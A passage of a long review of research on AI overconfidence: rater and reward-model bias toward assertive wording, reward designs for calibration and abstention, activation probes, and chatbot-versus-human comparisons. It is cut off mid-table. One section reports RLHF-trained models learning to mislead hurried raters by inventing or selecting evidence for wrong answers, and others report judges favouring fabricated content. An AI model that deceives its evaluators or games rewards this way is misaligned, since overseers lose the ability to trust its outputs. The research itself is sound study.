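Crowdworkers found over three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the researchers found half as many in the cautious responses as in the assertive ones. Because accuracy differed between the two tones, the experiment can't measure how much more factual an assertive tone alone makes a response look. But accuracy can't explain the crowdworkers' bias toward assertive responses, since those responses were less accurate. The complexity of a response had no such effect on the crowdworkers.

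Hosking and colleagues' rates are rough because the 300 responses were split among five conditions, with about 60 in each. They also acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for marking a pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. They resemble the rater who seldom checks facts. In the earlier example of the exact date, such a rater is assumed to catch the same share of errors whatever the tone. Here the crowdworkers counted more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but only about a tenth as many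 in assertive ones. Training on ratings like these would penalize a false claim less when it sounds confident.

Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores at 0.68, though people may perceive good answers as more assertive. Responses written under hidden instructions to be assertive scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while those written under instructions to be cautious scored lowest.

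### Raters mark down doubt

That lopsidedness may mean that raters dislike doubt but don't care much for emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this by sorting text into three kinds: plain ("It's Nouakchott"), emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott").

Researchers searched four public datasets of paired responses, one chosen and one rejected. Emphatic wording was slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

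In these data, human raters penalized expressions of doubt, but they also rated emphatic certainty below plain statements. This differs from the common claim that human feedback rewards certainty. A chatbot can please such raters just by leaving out expressions of doubt.

Raters only slightly preferred plain text to hedged text. They split between about 52 to 48 and 55 to 45, depending on how one reads "9% more often", although training can magnify a margin of that size. The comparison also didn't control for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Raters who cared only about correct answers would therefore reject hedged text more often than emphatic text.

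Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem in their next test by removing the answers. They used a small open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the datasets contain. But raters would not normally judge replies that stop before the answer, so the order of these scores is more trustworthy than their size.

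Zhou and colleagues compared a base model, a model fine-tuned on examples and a model trained with RLHF, all from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When asked to express certainty or doubt, the first two produced more hedges than emphatic statements, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF. Only the GPT-3 comparison therefore separates the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning. It covers just one model per stage, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

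Raters and the reward model both preferred plain wording to emphatic wording, but RLHF still increased emphatic wording, probably because the prompts asked for some marker of certainty or doubt. This discouraged plain statements, and emphatic wording scores better than hedging. When the nine chatbots weren't asked about certainty, only 5% of their answers contained either kind of marker.

### Reward models since then

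OpenAssistant's reward model is old and weak, and developers have since built much better ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork family, including one that led the public ranking RewardBench 2. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

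The researchers took questions from four sets covering mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and general reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should score direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

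The reward models did badly at the bottom of that ranking. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the direct wrong answer usually scored above the hedged wrong answer. The exception was the Allen Institute model on trivia. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the range across the four question sets. The last two give the average drop, in percentage points, in how often the model picked the right answer over a direct wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

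| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher | The same, after correction | Accuracy lost to a hedge | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

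On mathematics questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer more than 99% of the time, and above a hedged right answer 73.5% of the time. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore tend to reward direct wrong answers over hedged right ones.

The newer reward models penalized hedging much more than the OpenAssistant model did, so progress on general rankings did not remove the bias. The OpenAssistant model's bias was milder on full answers, where it favored the direct wrong answer 61% to 73% of the time, compared with 99.7% for unfinished replies. Its preference was still more lopsided than the choices in its training data. That doesn't prove that it amplified the raters' preference, since real pairs of responses differ in many ways besides hedging.

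Length may explain part of the difference between the old and new reward models. The hedge adds several words, and Fein and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model favored long answers while the newer models often penalized them. The Allen Institute model picked a concise right answer to a mathematics problem over a wrong one 81% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the right answer was long-winded. Those answers were hundreds of words long, though, so the few words added by a hedge may matter much less.

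The correction requires no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation h of any new answer before scoring it:

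h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α at 1, the score no longer responds to anything along p. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% both before and after.

Removing the penalty left most of the reward models close to neutral, although by the researchers' standard they should score the hedged wrong answer higher every time. But the scores now partly reflected the reward model's own competence. On questions where it had ranked the right answer first, it favored the direct version of that answer 56% to 77% of the time. On questions it had got wrong, it mostly favored the hedged version, except in mathematics for two of the Skywork models.

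The same technique worked less evenly on explicit confidence labels. The researchers adapted a test that Leng and colleagues published in 2025, adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer. They then measured how closely the label with the highest reward tracked the reward model's success on the question. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35. Removing the directions for the labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preference for high confidence evidently carried some information about correctness. Applying the correction at half strength left that model's correlation at 0.35.

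Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the corrected reward, so its effect on a chatbot's wording is unknown. Companies may also use reward models quite different from these open ones.

### Exact answers and vague ones

Besides tone, the theory predicts that raters who seldom check answers will favor exact ones over vague ones. A fair test would give people two answers of equal length, one with precise, hard-to-verify details and one more general, and vary whether the details are true. A literature search found no such test, though one may exist.

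Some researchers have studied AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers, rather than human raters. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" in which judges find an answer more credible if it contains citations, numbers or technical terms. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a similar preference for specific information even where something more general would serve better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that this bias encourages hallucination because judges neglect whether the details are true. *OffsetBias* also describes requests with a missing part, such as an instruction to summarize a text that the user forgot to include. A good response would ask for the text, but judges tend to favor one that invents its content. Training chatbots on the choices of AI judges could therefore reward fabrication directly, though these findings are little evidence of how human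 raters behave.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and reward models chose between ordinary responses and altered versions of them. The reward models chose vague responses full of broad claims more often than people did. This suggests that a reward model could weaken the raters' preference for specifics, so training might reward the exact date in the earlier example less than the raters' choices imply.

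Another possible explanation for overly specific answers does not involve ratings. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models assign to two completions of a statement, one specific and wrong, the other general and right. Larger models assigned a higher probability to the specific completion, while smaller models assigned a higher probability to the general one. The paper suggests that this comes from online text, since encyclopedias and news reports are usually specific. If so, text prediction alone would produce some of the false precision that critics attribute to human feedback. The suggestion is untested, but it makes a chatbot's overly specific answers weak evidence of what its raters liked.

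### How readers respond to confident text

Confident wording can mislead chatbot users as well as raters. Experiments on readers measure how much it misleads users, but they can't show that readers' reactions made any chatbot overconfident. This is because the experiments don't involve training a model, and deciding whether to rely on an answer is a different task from choosing the better of two.

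Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people for the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening of an AI agent's reply. Participants could rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, 86% when it was a plain statement and 10% when it was hedged.

Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers, half of them wrong, and learned after each round whether they had decided well. When the agent was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong, people decided correctly 97% of the time, which shows that they can make good use of informative hedges. In another version, the agent gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and matched its wording to its accuracy after that. Participants decided correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. When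 the agent instead hedged on five right answers, the figures were 66% and 98%. Early overconfidence therefore harmed decisions for longer than early hedging did, at least over 50 rounds of a trivia game.

How much readers trust an answer depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants a similar task in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pairing. They also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident wording. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on such wording to estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

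| Language | Readers rely on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak. The participants still relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones at every level of confidence, including when the answers were hedged. Readers may discount hedging where it is a matter of politeness or habit.

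These products are rough estimates because the error rates come from academic multiple-choice questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The prompt also required GPT-4o to use confident or doubtful wording. Reliance on strong wording in English was 66% here and 89% in the earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, so the figure varies with the phrases and the participants.

People also infer confidence from answers that don't express it in words. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch people or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each was. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants attributed more confidence to agents that responded quickly or seemed to find the decision easy, even when this was not justified. Since a chatbot can produce a wrong answer as fast as a right one, its speed may reassure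 people without good reason, and adding hedges to the text would not remove that cue.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on whether AI advice changes people's readiness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers had picked questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test after a new study* described a 2026 experiment with a matching design but credited it to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, whereas Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro work at universities in Paris, Rome and Milan.

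*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, an article in The Next Web, reports that participants said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when it was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which is a smaller rise, so the article's figures may come from only some of the experiments. It made little difference whether participants asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

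Paying participants for right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped somewhat. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* reports that the rate of "I don't know" answers rose from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%. Participants also sought and followed the AI's advice less. Even with money at stake, they declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI to consult.

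Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how people would do with a chatbot that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues also compared AI advice with no advice, rather than confident advice with hedged advice. Participants may have stopped answering "I don't know" simply because they had an answer in front of them. If so, better-calibrated wording would only partly restore their caution.

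## Training experiments: before and after, and with a changed reward

Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalize hedging, but they did not train a chatbot on the scores. Some researchers study how such signals affect a model's confidence by comparing the same model before and after post-training. This comparison is easy to make but hard to interpret, because post-training changes many things at once. Others train the same model with different rewards, which makes it easier to attribute any difference in calibration to the reward.

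### One model before and after post-training

The belief that post-training worsens calibration comes largely from two company reports. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to base models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format, though a "none of the above" option worsened their calibration. A model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated at first, but temperature scaling with a divisor of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

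OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known plots of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI did not break the change down by stage, so the plots don't show how much came from RLHF and how much from fine-tuning on examples.

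A single divisor corrects much of the miscalibration, which fits the theory that rewards sharpen a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives 99% to one of two answers. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 lowers this to 86%, and dividing by 4.1, the value that suited GPT-4o, lowers it to 75%. Kumaran and colleagues needed a divisor of 4.9 for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters and 29.3 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. The last of these would lower the 99% to 54%. DeepSeek's divisor may be so high partly because the model could write up to 5,000 tokens per question, while GPT-4o could write only three. Probabilities tend to become more extreme once a model has written out its working.

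The evidence that base models are well calibrated also comes mainly from multiple-choice questions. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solve mathematics problems step by step. The probability that each model gave to its answer had an ECE between 0.68 and 0.75. None of these models had been through RLHF, so a reward can't have caused the poor calibration.

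In the same period, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probability, and that chat training generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. The sharpening could affect stated confidence less because the number a chatbot writes out does not come directly from the probability of its answer. But stated confidence could be miscalibrated for other reasons, which later experiments traced.

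### From the reward model to the stated number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested reward models. They took pairs of responses, one better and one worse, from the test set RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models favored the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

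The researchers then asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after RLHF, and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 before and after direct preference optimization. The earlier versions' ratings were spread over the scale, while the later versions' ratings clustered near the top. Since both earlier versions had already been fine-tuned on examples, this comparison isolates the effect of preference training better than OpenAI's plots do.

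Finally, Leng and colleagues changed the reward, in two ways. One method retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. The other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r₀ + 2 (r₀ − average) (s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, "average" is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At s = 0.5 the reward stays at r₀. At s = 1 the reward is twice as far from the average as r₀ is, so a poor answer gets a lower reward when the model is confident in it. At s = 0 every response gets the average reward.

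The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six question sets. Ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy over the fine-tuned starting model, but it also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. Both altered rewards gave better calibration than ordinary RLHF, with similar or higher accuracy. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3's ECE on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. In a control run, the models were asked to state their confidence during training, but the original reward model was kept. This gave worse calibration than either new method, so practice at stating confidence does not account for the gain.

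The result is good evidence that preference training raises stated confidence and that a different reward can keep it lower. It is weaker evidence about how preference training has this effect. The training prompts in the ordinary RLHF runs did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model rated few or no answers that contained them. Its bias toward high scores is therefore very unlikely to have raised them directly. More likely, training for confident-sounding answers also raised the scores, which is consistent with the theory.

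The adjusted score also doesn't reward an honest probability. It is linear in s, so the best s is always at one end of the scale. If a response has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, the expected reward is highest at s = 1, and the model does best to claim complete certainty. The method uses no answer key, so correctness affects the score only through the reward model. The method improved calibration in these runs, but harder training on the same score could push stated confidence to the extremes.

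### Approval without accuracy, and answers without doubt

Wen and colleagues studied ways other than stated confidence that a model can win over a rater in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or completed a programming task. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

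Hosking and colleagues had shown that hurried raters miss assertive errors. Wen and colleagues add that a model trained under such conditions learns to make errors that are harder to catch. Some of its methods, such as inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer, did not depend on tone, so deleting every confident phrase would not have solved the problem. A test of calibration might also have missed it, because the models could mislead raters without becoming more confident.

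Theory predicts that right-or-wrong grading changes how often a model answers at all. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning models most heavily.

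Reasoning training weakens abstention, as the theory predicts, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. Some of the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's worked solutions rather than from automatic grading of their own answers. Those solutions nearly always end in an answer, so a model that copies them may learn always to give one. Imitation could therefore contribute as much to the effect as grading does.

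### Paying for an accurate probability

The obvious way to test whether the reward matters is to make it score confidence properly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had a model write an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

R = y − (q − y)²

This is correctness minus a Brier penalty. Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which averages to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

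E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q = p. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, and about 0.24 if it reports 95%. Honest reporting earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The open-rubric score with random thresholds has the same expression, so it favors the same behavior as this reward.

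Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model that honestly reported its chance p of being correct would earn −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.24 at 60%. It could score zero, which is better, by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. The correctness point removes this incentive because it raises the honest model's average score to p², which is never below zero. A logarithmic penalty would restore the incentive because it can grow without limit. At 60%, the honest model would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, again less than the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore requires a proper scoring rule with bounded scores.

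They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in this way and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, ECE was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, while accuracy differed by about a percentage point. On question sets unlike the training data, the model trained with the new reward was still better calibrated, but its ECE was about 0.2. A model can evidently learn to state accurate probabilities for a familiar kind of question without learning to do so in general.

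*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked models during training with Damani and colleagues' method and two newer ones, CoCA and DCPO. All three methods improved the Brier score and ECE, but AUROC, which ECE does not reflect, fell as training went on. A model can improve its ECE while its AUROC falls by lowering its confidence on every question to about its average accuracy. This would turn Model A into Model B in the earlier table of imaginary models.

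The reward doesn't favor this, since p² − (q − p)² is highest when the stated confidence q matches the probability p of being correct on each question. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. If a model writes "95%" on every attempt at a question, training has no evidence that "60%" would have scored better. The study found that the models tried few distinct confidence values per question during ordinary training. A preliminary round of fine-tuning called CalibSFT doubled the number of distinct values. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT gave better Brier scores, ECE and AUROC while preserving accuracy. The gains in calibration and discrimination held on most of the study's question sets and were largest where the ordinary method left the model very overconfident.

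### Paying for abstention

A Brier-based reward gives a model no incentive to decline to answer. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, slightly more than the zero it would earn for not answering. This suits users who read the reported confidence, but those who see only the answer get a poor guess.

*TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead scores abstention above a wrong answer, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the earlier rule, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Compared with training on a plain right-or-wrong reward, this reward reduced false answers by 28.9% and raised a truthfulness score by 21.1% across four sets of factual questions. The results held for Qwen and Llama models, with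 and without documents to consult.

The score counts right answers minus wrong ones, so replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the score even though the model has learned nothing new. The model may also lose some right answers, because answering only when its confidence is above 50% means skipping guesses that would sometimes have been right. Training with a fixed threshold teaches the model one policy for every use, however serious a mistake would be.

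Most of these controlled experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because running reinforcement learning several times on a frontier model would cost far too much. They show that training can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the reward. The size of the effect could be quite different in a commercial chatbot, which is trained for much longer and on a mixture of rewards.

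### Missing knowledge or poor reporting

A model might state too much confidence because it has no information about which of its answers are wrong, or because it has some information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Kumaran and colleagues measured stated confidence and token probability for four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. The table gives the results before and after correction on separate questions. The correction for token probabilities was temperature scaling. The correction for stated confidence replaced each label, such as "Almost certain", with roughly the share of answers with that label that were right, while keeping the labels in the same order.

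| Model | Stated: ECE | Stated, corrected | Token: ECE | Token, corrected | Stated: AUROC | Token: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

In the paper's main comparison, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, and token probability had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11. As in Kumaran's other experiment, only the token probabilities had been corrected. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in three of the four models when neither measure was corrected, much as Tian and colleagues found in 2023, and in all four when both were. The correction is little more than a lookup table and contains no information about particular questions, so most of the measured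 miscalibration came from badly scaled confidence values.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which no such table can improve. Stated confidence barely separated them. Token probability did better in every model, which suggests a failure in how the models report their confidence, but it was still far from perfect.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, could be used to predict whether its coming answer would be right. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that makes this prediction from the activations. Its AUROC peaked at 0.59, no better than token probability. If the activations contained more information about which facts Gemma had wrong, this kind of probe didn't find it.

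Miao and Ungar reached a more hopeful conclusion with mathematics problems. They asked models to solve each problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations recorded before the model began to answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained 55% of the variation in that share on new problems. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence when it was asked only how likely it was to solve the problem, and explained 85% of the variation in that confidence.

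Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the direction that tracked accuracy and the one that tracked stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two were nearly at right angles. A check using ten directions for each signal found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected of random directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

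The prompt affects how the signals for accuracy and stated confidence relate. Miao and Ungar also calculated each direction more simply, as the difference between average activations for high and low values. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations linked to higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. The usual practice is to ask for an answer and a confidence score together, which may be a poor way to learn what these models could report.

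To correct the model's stated confidence, the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each problem, then added a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to the activations until the stated number came close to the target. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The target comes from outside the model, through a probe that the researchers trained on its record of right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that the activations contain information about accuracy and that the stated number can be moved, but a model might never learn to connect the two without this intervention.

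The mechanism that sets a model's stated confidence seems to survive post-training. Steering directions taken from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions. Steering the Llama version from one end of the range to the other moved its average stated confidence from 11.4% to 95.8%. Information about accuracy can also survive. Yang and colleagues trained probes on three post-trained models to estimate how often each would solve problems from a mathematics set. The mean squared errors were 0.037 for Olmo 3 7B, 0.047 for Qwen3 8B and 0.022 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The probes were about as accurate as grading one attempt at each problem and assuming the model would always get the same result, which gave errors of 0.035, 0.054 and 0.024.

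The contrast between Gemma's weak probe and these stronger ones may come from the questions. A hard mathematics problem often looks hard, but the wording of a question about a prize winner gives little sign of whether the model ever learned the name. The studies also used different models and different targets, since Gemma's probe predicted a single answer and the others predicted a success rate over many attempts. The results tentatively suggest that models contain more information about the limits of their skills than their stated confidence reflects, and much less information about gaps in their memory for facts. Rewarding accurate confidence should therefore help more with skills than with factual recall.

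Kumaran and colleagues also found more direct evidence that confidence drives abstention by steering Gemma's activations. They took the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it to its activations on other questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they steered it most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when they steered it most strongly toward high confidence. Gemma therefore already connects an internal signal to the choice between answering and declining, and training can build on that connection.

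### Causes other than the reward

A neural network can be overconfident before it has learned anything. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, studied small networks that sort images into ten categories. A network's random starting weights happen to produce larger outputs for some categories than for others, so the untrained network may be far more than 10% sure of a category even though its accuracy is 10%, the level of chance. Cheon and Paik argue that this initial overconfidence persists through training.

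*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* tests a remedy for overconfidence in which a network trains on noise before it trains on real data. The researchers fed the network random pixels with random labels and drew new ones at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. The network learned to make the best possible prediction, which was 10% for each category. When real training followed, confidence and accuracy rose together. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was no longer distinguishable from zero. The warmed-up networks were also less confident when shown photographs of house numbers, which they had never been trained to recognize. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper online on April 9, 2026, according to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence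 and Improving Reliability*.

The experiment is well controlled, but it did not test a language model, even though the preprint uses it to explain language models' confident errors. Cheon and Paik acknowledge this but expect the result to carry over, because language models also output probabilities. Their own data give a reason to doubt that, since miscalibration was worst when a network was large and its training data scarce, and it shrank as the data grew. Language models train on enormous amounts of text. GPT-4's base model had an ECE of 0.007 on multiple-choice questions, so if its initial weights made it overconfident, little of that overconfidence remained on such questions before post-training began.

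Long training is a more plausible rival explanation. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared early and late versions of models during training or fine-tuning, on image classification and multiple-choice questions. Further training improved accuracy slightly but made calibration errors much larger. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards reporting true frequencies only on fresh data. Once a network fits its training examples, it can keep lowering its loss by raising the probability of their known answers toward 100%. This certainty carries over to new questions, which the network answers correctly less often. Base models see most of their text only a few times, but developers may train repeatedly on a small set of fine-tuning examples.

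Overtraining could therefore account for part of the damage to calibration in OpenAI's plots, which compare a model before and after all of its post-training. But neither overtraining nor initial weights can easily explain the results of Leng and colleagues. Their control run and the run with the retrained reward model started from the same fine-tuned network and used the same prompts, but differed in the reward. The run with the corrected reward ended up better calibrated.

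## The Carnegie Mellon comparison of chatbots and people

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial chatbot with a different reward, but they can ask it to estimate its score on a task and compare the estimate with the actual score. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, and gave the same tasks to 992 people. The four authors, psychologists and students at Carnegie Mellon University, published the paper in *Memory & Cognition* in July 2025. Press coverage focused on the claim that chatbots' confidence rises after they do badly, while people adjust theirs. The data support this claim for Gemini, support it on one task for ChatGPT, and contradict it for Claude Haiku.

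### The five tasks

The researchers typed every question into the ordinary chat windows by hand, using the best version that each company offered free at the time.

| Task | Dates | Items | People | Chatbots | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football results | Nov 2023 – Jan 2024 | 12–16 a week | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard (later Gemini) | 9 and 10 |
| Oscar winners | March 2024 | 9 | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 |
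| Sketch recognition | May – June 2024 | 20 | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 |
| Trivia | Jan – Feb 2025 | 22 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |
| Unpublished university facts | March 2025 | 30 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |

Five amateur artists drew the sketches, with 20 seconds for each, as in the game Pictionary. The trivia questions were about obscure quantities. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). The university questions drew on private records and a survey of bookstore prices. One asked whether the women's basketball team had higher average grades than the men's.

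The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Cash said that chatbots would probably get simple lookups such as capital cities right every time and be well calibrated on them. The results therefore apply to questions that chatbots often get wrong, and are weak evidence of how overconfident chatbots are on average in everyday use.

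### Confidence before and after

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. On the last three tasks, they also forecast their total score after a short practice round and estimated it again after finishing. They learned the right answers during practice but not during the main task, so the second estimate tests whether participants can tell how the task went without seeing the results. People earned small bonuses for accurate estimates.

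The "average miss" in the table is the distance between each participant's estimate and that participant's own score, averaged over all participants or runs. Cash and colleagues call this calibration error, but it concerns total scores and differs from ECE.

| Task and participant | Forecast | Later estimate | True score | Average miss, before | Average miss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (of 20)** | | | | | |
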